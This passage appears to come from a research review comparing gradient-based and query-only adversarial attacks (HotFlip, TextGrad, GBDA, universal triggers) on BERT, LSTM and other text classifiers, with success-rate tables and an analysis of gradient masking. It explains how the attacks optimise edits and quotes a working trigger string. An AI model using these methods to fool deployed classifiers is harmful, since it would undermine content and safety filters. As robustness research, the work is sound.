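It is unclear whether the gradient or the search failed. The paper's own attack had access only to a substitute classifier, an LSTM trained on half the data, and the description of HotFlip does not specify whether its gradients came from this LSTM or from RoBERTa. If they came from the LSTM, the experiment measured the transfer of adversarial examples rather than of the method. The search may also have stopped early. One of the paper's measures divides each success by the number of changed words. For HotFlip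 on the assistant requests, this measure was 0.09, the same as the drop in accuracy, as would be expected if most successful attacks changed a single word.

*TextGrad* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022) provides a much more informative comparison. The study attacked BERT-base, RoBERTa-large and ALBERT-xxlarge on five datasets and let each attack change up to 25% of the words. HotFlip and a query-only greedy search both chose from 50 replacements per position proposed by the matching masked language model. The greedy search ranked the words by importance, then tested replacements with forward passes. The table shows attack success rates in per cent.

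| Dataset | BERT: HotFlip | BERT: exact tests | RoBERTa: HotFlip | RoBERTa: exact tests | ALBERT: HotFlip | ALBERT: exact tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 56.1 | 87.8 | 23.3 | 91.1 | 18.4 | 88.5 |
| MNLI | 54.4 | 88.2 | 26.4 | 90.4 | 29.1 | 88.7 |
| RTE | 45.5 | 60.7 | 70.3 | 78.8 | 35.0 | 82.5 |
| QNLI | 48.1 | 68.0 | 49.9 | 63.7 | 44.3 | 62.7 |
| AG News | 49.3 | 60.4 | 52.1 | 62.4 | 55.4 | 73.3 |

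HotFlip worked on all three Transformers, but exact tests did better on each. Both attacks used the same kind of candidate list, so strict replacement rules can't explain the gap. On SST-2, exact tests succeeded on roughly nine in ten sentences for each model, so the lists contained damaging combinations for about that many. HotFlip found them for 56% of sentences with BERT but only 18% with ALBERT.

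This suggests that the gradient's usefulness varies a lot among Transformers, but the variation has no simple pattern. RoBERTa was much harder than BERT to attack with HotFlip on SST-2 and MNLI, slightly easier on QNLI and AG News, and far easier on RTE. The three models also differ in size and pretraining, and each had its own candidate lists. Comparing one Transformer with one LSTM on one dataset could lead to opposite conclusions, depending on the Transformer and the dataset.

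Hou and colleagues also varied the share of words that an attack on BERT could change on SST-2. At 5%, about one word in a twenty-word sentence, HotFlip succeeded on 9.3% of sentences and exact tests on 18.0%. At 30%, HotFlip succeeded on 60.0% and exact tests on 90.1%. Because HotFlip already lagged behind when it could change only about one word, errors that build up over several edits do not fully explain the gap.

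The limit on candidates made the attack much harder. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a single HotFlip flip changed BERT's prediction on 31.7% of sentiment examples, more than three times the success rate in Hou and colleagues' test at 5%. Wang and colleagues' version could use tokens that make no sense in context, and in one review it replaced "solid" with "outright" and "examination" with "coli". It chose positions by gradient length alone, a weaker rule than the original HotFlip's joint search, so the freedom to use any token probably explains most of the difference.

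### Signs of gradient masking after robust training

Hou and colleagues repeated the comparison on six BERT classifiers trained for robustness. One of the training methods, FreeLB, adds small damaging changes to the embeddings at each training step. On SST-2, HotFlip's success rate was 56.1% against ordinary BERT and 23.8% against the FreeLB version. The success rate of exact tests fell much less, from 87.8% to 78.6%. A developer who used HotFlip alone would wrongly conclude that FreeLB had more than halved BERT's vulnerability.

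The other five training methods show a similar pattern on RTE. They lowered HotFlip's success rate from 45.5% to between 25% and 34%, while exact tests succeeded on 55% to 73% of texts, compared with 60.7% for ordinary BERT. FreeLB was the exception, as HotFlip succeeded about as often against it as against ordinary BERT.

These results look like an unintended form of the gradient masking that Wang and colleagues created on purpose. A plausible cause is that training against small changes flattens the loss near each embedding without protecting the model against token replacements. HotFlip uses the gradient only to rank candidate tokens, so a smaller gradient alone would not hurt it. The flattening must also have made the ranking worse. The gradients still contained useful information, because Hou and colleagues' own gradient attack, which recomputes the gradient at many different texts,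 succeeded on at least 89% of SST-2 sentences for every robustly trained model.

The fast gradient projection method, another approach to robust training, quickly generates adversarial examples for a model to learn from. According to *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021), the method works only for models that take context-independent word vectors as input, so it adds little evidence about BERT.

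### Universal triggers

A universal trigger is a short sequence of tokens that causes errors when added to any text. Wallace and colleagues find one with the HotFlip score, averaging the gradient over a batch of texts. The search starts from a neutral sequence such as "the the the" and selects the top candidates at each trigger position. A beam search then moves from left to right and keeps the sequences that do best on the whole batch. The search uses the loss for the attacker's target label, so it lowers the loss instead of raising it.

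Averaging over a batch makes the task easier in one respect, because errors specific to one text partly cancel. The attacker also doesn't have to preserve the meaning of any existing word. Wallace and colleagues tested the method on recurrent and attention-based classifiers from before BERT, and later researchers applied it to Transformers.

In *Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection*, Xu, Broda and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned LEGAL-BERT, a BERT model pretrained on legal text, to flag unfair clauses in online platforms' terms of service, then used a token-level gradient attack on it. Inserting an eight-token trigger ("purchased another opponent shall testify unless actuarial opponent") in the middle of each unfair clause reduced accuracy on those clauses from 80.1% to 16.9%. Longer triggers reduced accuracy more, and triggers worked better at the beginning of a clause than in the middle or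 at the end.

They also built triggers without any access to the model, by taking the eight words most strongly associated with fair clauses in the training data. The better of two such triggers reduced accuracy to about 60%. Word statistics therefore account for part of the drop in accuracy, but the gradient-guided search lowered it much further. Some of that difference arises because the beam search tested candidates on the model, whereas the statistical triggers were chosen without testing.

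*Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) uses a better control. It compares gradient-guided triggers with the best of 256 random ones, giving each method the same number of candidates. The gradient-guided triggers were clearly more damaging, so their advantage did not come only from testing many candidates.

A trigger can change the truth of the sentence it is added to, which is a problem when attacking a fact-checking classifier. *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text* (2022) therefore adds a second objective to a trigger search against a RoBERTa fact-checker. The search favours triggers that keep the claim similar to the original, as rated by a separate RoBERTa model. *On Robust Prefix-Tuning for Text Classification* (2022) examines what a trigger does inside a language model adapted to classify film reviews. In one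 example, a measure that multiplies gradients by attention weights assigned most of the importance to the trigger "lifts mates who" rather than to the words of the review.

Le, Park and Lee (2020), in *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY*, show that attacks using the same gradient score can differ greatly in effect depending on their rules. They limited each attack on a CNN to two tokens per sentence. On SST, the CNN's accuracy was 90.1% or 60.3% under HotFlip with a similarity limit, depending on the target category, and 2.8% or 0.2% under a two-token trigger. When they discarded the triggered texts that failed a similarity test, accuracy was still only about 30%.

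Their main subject is a defence that exploits the attacker's gradient search. A developer trains the classifier to react strongly to a few secret words, so that an attacker who follows the gradient tends to land on those words or their neighbours. A second network then detects the resulting triggers. With five secret words per category, it caught between 85% and 100% of triggers made for BERT, depending on the dataset, even when the attacker avoided the 20 best candidates at each step. This is consistent with BERT's gradients leading the search to powerful swaps. But a simpler detector, trained on triggers from the developer's own attacks, did almost as well on BERT, apparently because the search keeps finding the same few triggers.

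### From single swaps to a distribution over texts

*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* presents an attack called GBDA, which adjusts the probability of every vocabulary item at every position instead of choosing one swap at a time. GBDA turns these probabilities into text only at the end.

The attack stores its state in a matrix Θ with one row per position and one column per vocabulary item. The softmax of each row gives the token probabilities for that position. For a text of 50 tokens and a vocabulary of 30,000, Θ has 1.5 million adjustable entries. At the start, the entry for each original token is 12 or 15 and all others are zero, which gives the original token a probability of about 84% (for 12) or 99% (for 15).

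A classifier can't compute a gradient through a random choice of token. GBDA therefore replaces the choice with a random mixture. It adds noise n from a Gumbel distribution to every entry of Θ and computes

p_ij = exp((Θ_ij + n_ij)/T) / Σ_v exp((Θ_iv + n_iv)/T)

where p_ij is the weight of token j at position i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. This is the Gumbel-softmax formula. The classifier receives the mixed embedding Σ_j p_ij e_j at each position. The temperature T controls how close the mixture is to a single token. If two tokens have noisy entries of 2 and 1, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27 when T is 1, but 0.99995 and 0.00005 when T is 0.1.

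The attack then lowers a margin loss,

max(z_y − max_{k≠y} z_k + κ, 0)

where z_y is the classifier's score for the correct category and z_k its score for another one. If the correct category scores 4, the best wrong one scores 1 and κ is 5, the loss is 8. It reaches zero once a wrong category leads by 5, and from then on the attack has no reason to make the text more damaging.

Two penalties keep the text readable and close to the original. For fluency, a language model that predicts each token from the earlier ones penalizes improbable sequences. This model must use the same vocabulary as the classifier, so the attack on BERT required training a new one. For similarity, a measure called BERTScore matches each original token's context-dependent vector with the closest vector in the new text and gives rare words more weight. The full objective is the margin loss plus a weighted sum of the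 two penalties.

GBDA takes 100 optimization steps and averages the gradient over ten random mixtures at each step. It then draws up to 100 actual texts from the final probabilities and stops at the first one the classifier gets wrong.

Without the fluency penalty, the attack tends to produce nonsense. In a news story about Turkey's talks with the European Union, it changed "European Commission" to "Thecom Commission". With the penalty, the text read better, but the attack changed the story's meaning by writing "eurozone Union" and moving the talks from Turkey to Barcelona. The prediction changed from World to Business.

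### What averaging adds to one linear estimate

GBDA and HotFlip use closely related formulas. Let ē be the mixed embedding at one position, g the gradient of the loss J with respect to it, and p_j the weight of token j. The chain rule gives

∂J/∂Θ_j = (p_j/T) · (e_j − ē) · g

This is the HotFlip score with the mixed embedding in place of the old token's, multiplied by p_j/T. The methods differ mainly in where they compute g. HotFlip computes it once, at the current text, and uses it to predict the effect of fully replacing one token with another. GBDA computes it at a thousand different mixtures and takes a small step after every ten.

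The saturated attention head from the earlier table shows why this can help. At the original text, where the score s was 6, the gradient predicted that the attention weight would fall by 0.02, but the true fall was 0.88. At an even mixture of the old and new tokens, s is 2, the curve is steep, and the same calculation predicts a fall of 0.84. Using the average slope over the whole line from one token to the other would give exactly 0.88. GBDA's mixtures are not spread evenly along that line, so its average only roughly approximates the true one, but it is much less likely than the gradient at the original text to miss the steep part entirely.

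Mixing also changes several positions at once, which can help find swaps that work only in combination. A step-by-step search tends to miss these. Some of GBDA's mixtures contain a little of each swap, so the gradient for one swap can reflect the presence of the other.

A mixture of embeddings is not a text, so the classifier never saw such input in training, and a mixture that fools it may have no counterpart among real tokens. GBDA reduces this problem by drawing up to 100 texts at the end, of which only one has to succeed.

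Hou and colleagues measured how much averaging contributes to their attack, TextGrad. It has one set of probabilities for which positions to change and another for which candidate to use there. At each of 20 steps, TextGrad draws 20 actual texts from these probabilities, which avoids the artificial mixtures, and averages their gradients. If the attack fails, it starts again, up to ten times. The table compares success rates on BERT, in per cent, for versions of TextGrad, for HotFlip and for exact tests.

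| Dataset | HotFlip | TextGrad, no sampling or restarts | TextGrad, no restarts | Exact tests | Full TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 56.1 | 78.3 | 90.3 | 87.8 | 93.5 |
| MNLI | 54.4 | 85.4 | 91.9 | 88.2 | 94.1 |
| RTE | 45.5 | 59.0 | 67.4 | 60.7 | 71.9 |
| QNLI | 48.1 | 55.1 | 65.3 | 68.0 | 70.5 |
| AG News | 49.3 | 54.2 | 68.9 | 60.4 | 74.5 |

Sampling raised TextGrad's success rate by 6 to 15 percentage points. With sampling, TextGrad did better than exact tests on four of the five datasets, even with no restarts, whereas it had done worse on all five without sampling. Because all these attacks drew their candidates from the same source, the results are good evidence that a Transformer's gradients can guide a search at least as well as greedy exact tests can. They also suggest that much of HotFlip's weakness comes from relying on a single gradient and a simple search.

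The better results take more computation. One TextGrad attempt requires 400 gradient calculations. Its attacks on SST-2 took 3.7 seconds on average, compared with 11.4 seconds for GBDA and between 1 and 2 seconds for several query-only attacks.

### GBDA's results and the query-only baselines

The 2021 evaluation of GBDA used 1,000 texts from each dataset. Its targets were GPT-2, a decoder; BERT, an encoder; and XLM, a Transformer pretrained on English and German. The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after the white-box attack.

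| Dataset | GPT-2: clean | GPT-2: attacked | XLM: clean | XLM: attacked | BERT: clean | BERT: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 94.8 | 6.6 | 94.4 | 5.4 | 95.1 | 2.5 |
| IMDB | 93.8 | 7.6 | 87.6 | 0.1 | 93.0 | 3.0 |
| Yelp | 97.8 | 2.9 | 96.3 | 3.4 | 97.3 | 4.7 |
| DBPedia | 99.2 | 5.2 | 99.1 | 7.6 | 99.2 | 7.1 |

On MNLI, accuracy under attack was between 1.3% and 13.5%. All these figures come from retokenized texts. Retokenizing changed about 2% of tokens, but most of the affected texts still fooled the classifier. The same probabilities also produced texts that fooled other models.

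These results give no sign that a decoder's causal mask makes gradients useless, or that any of the three Transformers resists this kind of attack. At the time, they were the clearest demonstration that gradient-based text attacks work on Transformer classifiers.

The comparison with other attacks is weaker evidence about gradients. On AG News, three query-only attacks, which test their edits with forward passes, reduced BERT's accuracy to 10.6% (BERT-Attack), 12.6% (TextFooler) and 13.0% (BAE), compared with 2.5% for GBDA. On IMDB, they reduced it to 11.4%, 13.6% and 24.0%, respectively, compared with 3.0% for GBDA. TextFooler replaces words with near neighbours in a set of word vectors that places synonyms close together, while BERT-Attack and BAE take their replacements from a masked language model.

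GBDA had full access to the model and an objective with adjustable penalties, while the other attacks could only query the model and limited their replacements with fixed rules. The comparison also leaves out HotFlip, so it doesn't show how much, if at all, GBDA improved on plain flips. When Hou and colleagues ran GBDA themselves, it succeeded on 70.3% of AG News texts with BERT, compared with about 97% implied by the original accuracies. They had set a heavy similarity penalty on this dataset because the texts were otherwise of very low quality.

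Recent work has mostly moved away from white-box attacks on classifiers of this size. *destroR* (2025), a benchmark for Bangla text classifiers, describes TextFooler and BAE as standard baselines and mentions HotFlip as background. *PivotAttack* (2026) requires even less access to the model, using only the predicted label, and *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) uses evolutionary search. *Breaking BERT* (2025) is an exception, using gradients to attack a BERT tweet classifier. None of this work appears to update the comparison between plain flips and exact tests, so Hou and colleagues' 2022 figures are still the best available.

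### What counts as a successful attack

Reported success rates depend heavily on which edits researchers allow. BAE's success rate against BERT on AG News is about 86% in the GBDA comparison, 68% in Hou and colleagues' tests, and 14% in those of Hauser and colleagues, who required BAE to keep the sentence's similarity score above 0.936. The fine-tuned copies of BERT also differ between these tests.

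The rules also differ between attacks. The version of BERT-Attack in *TextAttack* (2020) may change up to 40% of the words and requires a sentence similarity of only 0.2. The HotFlip version may change at most two words and keeps the original attack's strict rules on word similarity and part of speech. *BERT-ATTACK* (2020) reports an average accuracy under attack below 10%. HotFlip would probably be much less effective with its default settings, but comparing the two recipes would mainly measure the difference in rules.

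Hauser and colleagues argue that most of the successful word-substitution attacks on BERT do not produce valid adversarial examples, because the edits change the meaning of the text. To test this, they showed crowd workers pairs of original and replacement words from four query-only attacks, with and without the surrounding text, and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how well the replacement preserved the meaning.

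In context, TextFooler's replacements had the highest average score, at 3.5, and BAE's had the lowest, at 1.9. Only 24% of TextFooler's replacements and 3% of BAE's scored above 5, the level for "somewhat agree". A word can fit its context perfectly and still mean something else, but BAE's poor result is striking because its strict sentence-similarity rule should have prevented large changes in meaning.

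Hauser and colleagues count an attack as valid only if every word replacement in it is valid. If each replacement has a 24% chance of being valid, an attack with two replacements is valid 6% of the time and one with three about 1% of the time. Using the actual numbers of replacements, they estimate that between 96% and 99% of the successful attacks fail to preserve meaning.

This calculation wrongly treats the replacements as independent. Its standard is also strict, because a news story can lose its exact meaning and still clearly belong under Sports. Whether the correct category has changed seems more relevant for a classifier. Hou and colleagues tested this by asking four people to judge the sentiment of 100 successful TextGrad examples from SST-2 without seeing the originals. Their answers matched the original label only 43.5% of the time for TextGrad and 39.8% for BAE. Guessing would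 have given 50%, so the attacks often reversed the sentiment for human readers too.

If the sample is typical, TextGrad's 93.5% success rate on SST-2 corresponds to real errors on about 41% of sentences. HotFlip's 56.1% probably overstates real errors to a similar degree, since its candidates came from the same source.

Attacks succeed much less often under stricter similarity rules. When Hauser and colleagues required a word similarity above 0.5, BERT-Attack's success rate on AG News fell from 79.4% to 20.7%, and BAE's fell from 14.3% to 0.3%. The rate for PWWS, which takes synonyms from the WordNet dictionary, fell from 65.0% to 16.4%. Training on text with words randomly replaced by similar ones also reduced TextFooler's success rate on Yelp from 90.5% to 29.8%. BERT thus seems considerably more robust to genuine synonyms than the attacks' reported success rates suggest.

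Replacing "good" with "bad" is a poor test of a classifier's robustness because it can change the correct category. The swap can still be used to test the gradient, because it changes the classifier's loss and researchers can check how well a first-order estimate predicts that change. They can therefore include every token in the vocabulary when measuring gradient quality, but measuring robustness requires replacements that leave the correct category unchanged.

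## Recurrent, convolutional and Transformer models attacked side by side

Suppose a gradient attack fools an LSTM on 80% of texts and BERT on 40%. BERT may be more robust, its gradient may be misleading, or the search may stop too early, and the success rates alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

To distinguish a robust model from one with a misleading gradient, a researcher can attack each model with three searches that allow the same edits and use similar amounts of computation. One picks edits at random, one follows the gradient, and one uses only the model's outputs. A robust model resists all three, but a misleading gradient weakens only the gradient search. Suppose random edits succeed on the LSTM 50% of the time, the gradient search 80% and the output-only search 90%. On BERT, the rates are 10%, 40% and 50%. The gradient search covers 30 of the 40 points between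 the random and output-only searches on both models, so BERT is more robust but its gradient is just as useful. If the gradient search had reached only 15% on BERT, it would have covered 5 of the 40 points, and a misleading gradient would be the likely cause.

No one appears to have published this full comparison for a Transformer and an older architecture. Several studies contain parts of it.

Comparing a gradient attack with a query-only one can mislead even when the architecture stays the same. *In and Out-of-Domain Text Adversarial Robustness via Label Smoothing* (2022) tests label smoothing, which trains a classifier to give the correct category a probability below 1. On AG News, this reduced GBDA's success rate against BERT from 98.6% to 68.9% and left accuracy on clean texts almost unchanged. The success rates of query-only attacks such as TextFooler fell less. This looks like gradient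 masking, but GBDA may also have weakened while the gradient stayed accurate. Under the usual formula, the smoothing value in this test (0.45) sets a target of 66% for the correct category and 11% for each of the other three, so the correct category's score leads by only about 1.8. With scores this close, each damaging edit changes them by less, and GBDA's penalties for odd wording and altered meaning carry more weight.

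### Attacks that use no gradient

Hsieh and colleagues attacked a bidirectional LSTM with an attention layer, a fine-tuned BERT, and a smaller BERT with three layers and no pretraining. They used 100 test inputs that every model had classified correctly and changed one word in each. Their greedy attack replaces each word in turn with a vector of zeros to find the word that most affects the output. It then tries other words from the vocabulary at that position until one causes an error or none are left. The table shows success rates in per cent on Yelp reviews and MNLI. The small BERT was too inaccurate on MNLI to include.

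| One-word attack | Yelp: LSTM | Yelp: small BERT | Yelp: BERT | MNLI: LSTM | MNLI: BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word at a random position | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 17.8 | 9.2 |
| Listed synonyms at every position | 27 | 15 | 6 | 63 | 56 |
| Any word at the position with most attention | 62 | 35 | 17 | 78 | 54 |
| Any word at the greedily chosen position | 79 | 53 | 52 | 95 | 75 |

None of these attacks uses a gradient, so the results concern robustness, not gradient quality. The synonym attack tries every listed synonym of every word, so it found fewer damaging one-word synonym swaps for BERT because fewer existed on these texts, not because the search missed them. The greedy attack could miss a damaging swap at a position it never tried.

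Hsieh and colleagues conclude that self-attention makes models more robust with or without pretraining. The results for the small BERT support this, since the greedy attack succeeded on it about as often as on the full BERT and much less often than on the LSTM. But the two BERTs differ in depth as well as pretraining (the small one has a quarter as many layers), so the two effects could have cancelled out. Synonym attacks succeeded less often on the full BERT than on the small one (6% against 15%), although a difference of nine texts in a hundred could be partly chance.

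Human judgments weaken the result further. Hsieh and colleagues showed people examples from a version of the greedy attack that favours replacements with little effect on the model's sentence embedding. This version succeeded on 78% of Yelp reviews for the LSTM and 50% for BERT, but people chose the original sentiment for only 52.1% of the LSTM's examples and 68.8% of BERT's. If these examples were typical of the successful attacks, the attack caused real errors on about 41% of reviews for the LSTM and 34% for BERT, which reduces the difference from 28 points to about 6.

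*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) also tested a CNN. Its attack, TextFooler, chooses which words to replace by deleting each in turn and measuring how much the correct category's score falls. On film-review sentences from the MR dataset, it reduced accuracy from 78.0% to 2.8% for the CNN, from 80.7% to 3.1% for an LSTM and from 86.0% to 11.5% for BERT. After the attack, BERT also had the highest accuracy on the other four classification datasets, and on all five, TextFooler had to change a larger share of the words when attacking BERT than when attacking the other models.

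BERT's advantage shrinks when the attack uses a stronger search. In *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022) gave several attacks the same five substitutes per word and let them change up to a quarter of the words. On MR, TextFooler succeeded on 55.0% of sentences against a bidirectional LSTM and 33.8% against BERT. Their own search, which keeps several partly edited texts and looks ahead to choose the next position to change, succeeded on 74.4% and 65.0%. More than half of BERT's apparent advantage therefore came from TextFooler's weaker search. On the two other datasets, TextFooler also missed more successful attacks against BERT than against the LSTM.

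Yang and colleagues then tested every combination of up to four swaps on a sample of about 200 texts per dataset, so the results did not depend on a search method. The table shows the percentage of texts for which at least one combination caused an error. IMDB contains long film reviews. SNLI is a language-inference task like MNLI, with shorter texts.

| Dataset | One swap: LSTM | One swap: BERT | Up to three swaps: LSTM | Up to three swaps: BERT |
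|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 36.0 | 20.0 | 72.0 | 56.5 |
| IMDB | 15.6 | 12.7 | 45.5 | 38.5 |
| SNLI | 56.9 | 71.4 | 82.5 | 92.4 |

BERT was more robust than the LSTM on both sets of film reviews but less robust on SNLI, even though its clean accuracy on SNLI was six points higher. A weak search or poor gradients cannot explain this reversal. It also shows that one dataset is not enough to rank the two architectures. Exhaustive testing is practical only for short texts and short lists. For BERT on IMDB, showing that a review had no damaging combination of three swaps took nearly two hours on average.

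Pretraining may matter more than self-attention for robustness to these attacks. In *Double Perturbation*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021) attacked five kinds of sentiment classifier on SST-2. A CNN, an LSTM, a three-layer Transformer and a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order, all had clean accuracies between 81.4% and 82.5%. A genetic search over synonyms succeeded on 73% of sentences for the small Transformer, 62% for the CNN, 60% for the LSTM and 57% for the bag-of-words model. Its success rate was lowest, at 41%, for pretrained BERT, which had a clean accuracy of 92.7%. The BAE attack also succeeded most often on the small Transformer (74.3%) and least often on BERT (61.5%).

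This contradicts Hsieh and colleagues' finding that a small BERT, with three layers and no pretraining, was harder to fool than an LSTM. The two experiments differ in the dataset, the number of words the attack could change and the permitted replacements. Together, they give little reason to attribute BERT's robustness to self-attention alone.

### Gradient-guided swaps in translation models

Michel and colleagues used gradients to attack both architectures in models that translate Czech, German and French into English. They made three substitutions per sentence, choosing each position and replacement with the HotFlip score but keeping only the sign of each gradient entry. One version of the attack replaced a word only with one of its ten nearest neighbours in the model's embedding space. Another only swapped letters inside a word to create a misspelling.

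They measured damage with chrF, a score for how many short character sequences a translation shares with a human reference. Damage is the fall in chrF divided by its original value, so a drop from 50 to 40 counts as 20%, and an attack that improves a translation counts as zero. Dividing by the original value makes it easier to compare models that translate well with models that translate badly. The table shows the average damage in per cent.

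| Input unit and language | Neighbour swaps: LSTM | Neighbour swaps: Transformer | Letter swaps: LSTM | Letter swaps: Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words, Czech | 15.0 | 20.7 | 24.1 | 21.6 |
| Words, German | 15.6 | 20.0 | 24.9 | 23.2 |
| Words, French | 15.2 | 18.6 | 23.6 | 21.8 |
| Subwords, Czech | 15.0 | 19.0 | 18.7 | 17.0 |
| Subwords, German | 16.3 | 18.6 | 19.2 | 18.4 |
| Subwords, French | 17.1 | 18.6 | 19.8 | 17.9 |

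The Transformers suffered more from neighbour swaps and less from letter swaps in all six settings. The figures given earlier from *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* match these results, so the two works should count as one piece of evidence.

With no limit on replacements, the damage was 25.4% to 27.0% for the LSTMs and 24.0% to 25.3% for the Transformers. The attack therefore did more damage to the Transformers than to the LSTMs when it was limited to replacements nearby in embedding space, and slightly less when it could also use distant ones. This would be expected if a Transformer's gradient were accurate for nearby replacements but less reliable for distant ones. But the Transformers may just have been more sensitive to nearby replacements, regardless of gradient quality. The experiment has no random or exact-test control to separate these explanations.

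The letter swaps provide even less evidence about how well gradients rank replacements. In the word-based models, every misspelling had to fall outside the vocabulary, and all unknown words share one embedding. The gradient could therefore guide only the choice of which word to misspell.

Hsieh and colleagues also found a Transformer translator more robust to typos than an LSTM. One typo per sentence reduced BLEU by 46% for the LSTM and by 25% for the Transformer. They trained the LSTM themselves but used a public Transformer, so differences in training may account for some of the gap.

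Translation results are also an imperfect guide to classification. A translation model produces many words, and errors can build up across them, whereas a classifier makes an error only when another category scores higher than the correct one. A good translation model should also change its output when a source word changes meaning, so some of the change counted as damage is correct behaviour. The LSTM translation models also used attention, which reduces the contrast between the architectures.

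### HotFlip on an LSTM and BERT classifier

*SemAttack* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) directly compares word-level HotFlip attacks on two classifiers, BERT and an LSTM with a self-attention layer that sets how much each word's state contributes to the prediction. The two models had almost identical clean accuracy on Yelp reviews with one to five stars (70.6% and 70.5%), but BERT's was higher on SNLI (82.9% compared with 71.6%).

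Their own attack, SemAttack, also uses gradients. It moves the embeddings by gradient descent for up to 100 steps and repeatedly replaces them with the closest permitted tokens, which include typos, dictionary synonyms and words that BERT represents similarly in context. The table shows success rates in per cent.

| Attack | Yelp: LSTM | Yelp: BERT | SNLI: LSTM | SNLI: BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
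| HotFlip | 16.3 | 71.5 | 32.3 | 83.3 |
| TextFooler, query-only | 17.5 | 84.7 | 52.9 | 73.2 |
| BERT-Attack, query-only | 65.0 | 95.4 | 62.8 | 88.9 |
| SemAttack, white-box | 88.1 | 97.6 | 86.2 | 92.6 |

HotFlip worked much better on the Transformer than on the LSTM, the kind of network it originally targeted. It fooled the LSTM on only 16.3% of reviews. The LSTM's robustness alone cannot explain this, because SemAttack fooled the same model on 88.1%. SemAttack's success also shows that the LSTM's gradients were informative enough to guide a strong attack, although SemAttack's wider choice of edits helped.

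Whether HotFlip trailed query-only attacks by more on the LSTM or on BERT depended on which attack it was compared with. It trailed BERT-Attack by 49 points on Yelp and 31 on SNLI for the LSTM, but by 24 and 6 for BERT. It trailed TextFooler on Yelp by 1 point for the LSTM and 13 for BERT. On SNLI, it trailed TextFooler by 21 points for the LSTM but led by 10 for BERT. The attacks also used different candidate words, and Wang, Xu and colleagues ran the query-only ones on separately trained copies of the models. These gaps are therefore weak evidence about gradient quality.

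HotFlip changed an average of 14.9% of the words in Yelp reviews when attacking BERT, or about 20 words in a review of average length, but only 2.5%, or about three words, when attacking the LSTM. The LSTM's rate may be low because the search stopped early, or because the average covers only the easy texts on which the attack succeeded.

*TextBugger* (2018) tested a white-box attack on a CNN, an LSTM and logistic regression. The attack uses gradients to rank words, then misspells or replaces them. On a dataset of toxic comments, it succeeded on 82.5% of texts for the CNN, 94.8% for the LSTM and 92.3% for logistic regression, compared with 1.4% or less for random edits. Logistic regression's score is a weighted sum of its inputs, so a first-order estimate of that score has no curvature error. The attack still did slightly better on the LSTM, so a higher success rate evidently does not imply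 a more accurate gradient.

### Choosing words by gradient or deletion

Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, come closest to the comparison described at the start. They attacked BERT and an LSTM with the same lists of substitutes and varied only the order in which the search visits words. One version ranks words by the length of the loss gradient, another ranks them by the effect of deleting each word, and a third visits them in random order. At each word, all versions test every permitted substitute on the model and keep the best one.

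The order of edits matters because the edited text must stay similar to the original. An early edit to an unimportant word can use up some of the permitted change and rule out a better edit later. The table shows success rates in per cent for attacks using substitutes from HowNet, a dictionary that describes words by their basic units of meaning.

| Dataset and model | Random order | Gradient order | Deletion order |
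|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, LSTM | 88.3 | 90.0 | 95.2 |
| Yelp, BERT | 72.3 | 77.6 | 91.9 |
| MR, LSTM | 68.0 | 76.6 | 80.2 |
| MR, BERT | 48.8 | 56.6 | 53.6 |
| SNLI, BERT | 82.6 | 68.4 | 84.8 |

On Yelp, gradient order achieved 27% of the improvement from random to deletion order for BERT (5.3 of 19.6 points) and 25% for the LSTM (1.7 of 6.9 points), so by this measure the two gradients were about equally useful. Gradient order trailed deletion order by more for BERT (14.3 points) than for the LSTM (5.2), but this is weak evidence that BERT's gradient is less useful, because the LSTM was so easy to fool that there was little room for a gap.

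On MR, gradient order achieved 70% of the improvement for the LSTM and did better than deletion order for BERT. With the other two lists of substitutes, which allow fewer successful attacks, gradient and deletion order differed by at most 2.8 points for either model. These results don't show a consistent disadvantage for either architecture.

On SNLI, gradient order was 14 points worse than random order for BERT. The cause is unclear, and without an LSTM result we can't tell whether the gap is specific to Transformers. The result contradicts Jin and colleagues' remark that finding important words is trivial for an attacker with access to gradients.

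The experiment tests only part of what HotFlip uses the gradient for. The survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) points out that gradient length ignores direction. Yoo and colleagues also always choose the replacement by exact tests. Two models could therefore have equally useful gradient lengths but differ in how well their gradients rank replacements.

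The other evidence on the order in which attacks change words comes only from Transformers. *BERT-ATTACK* reports that BERT's accuracy on MNLI under attack was 7.9% when the most important words were changed first, 20.2% when the order was random and 27.2% when the least important words were changed first. Its ranking uses no gradients, but the results show how much a good order can strengthen an attack. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025) instead looks for the altered words in texts that have already been attacked. In RoBERTa and the other Transformers tested, gradient-based rankings located these words more reliably than attention scores or chance, especially after word-level attacks.

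Gradient ranking also takes less computation, because deletion needs a separate forward pass for each word. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021) reports that switching TextFooler from deletion to gradient ranking made it about twice as fast. In Yoo and colleagues' Yelp test, successful attacks on BERT took 189 queries on average with gradient ranking and 364 with deletion. But Yoo and colleagues set no query limit, so the success rates in the table don't compare the two methods at equal numbers of queries. *WADBERT* (2026), which tests attacks on detectors of malicious web requests, warns against comparing query counts directly when one attack also uses gradients.

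### Differences that architecture does not explain

The table below gives one or two results from each comparison. The figures are success rates in per cent, except for translation, where they show the damage to chrF. The figures for Jin and colleagues are calculated from the accuracies before and after the attack.

| Study | Attack | Use of gradient | Permitted edits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
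| Hsieh and colleagues | Greedy replacement | None | One word, any replacement | Yelp: LSTM 79, small BERT 53, BERT 52 |
| Yang and colleagues | Exhaustive test | None | One word, five substitutes | MR: LSTM 36, BERT 20; SNLI: LSTM 57, BERT 71 |
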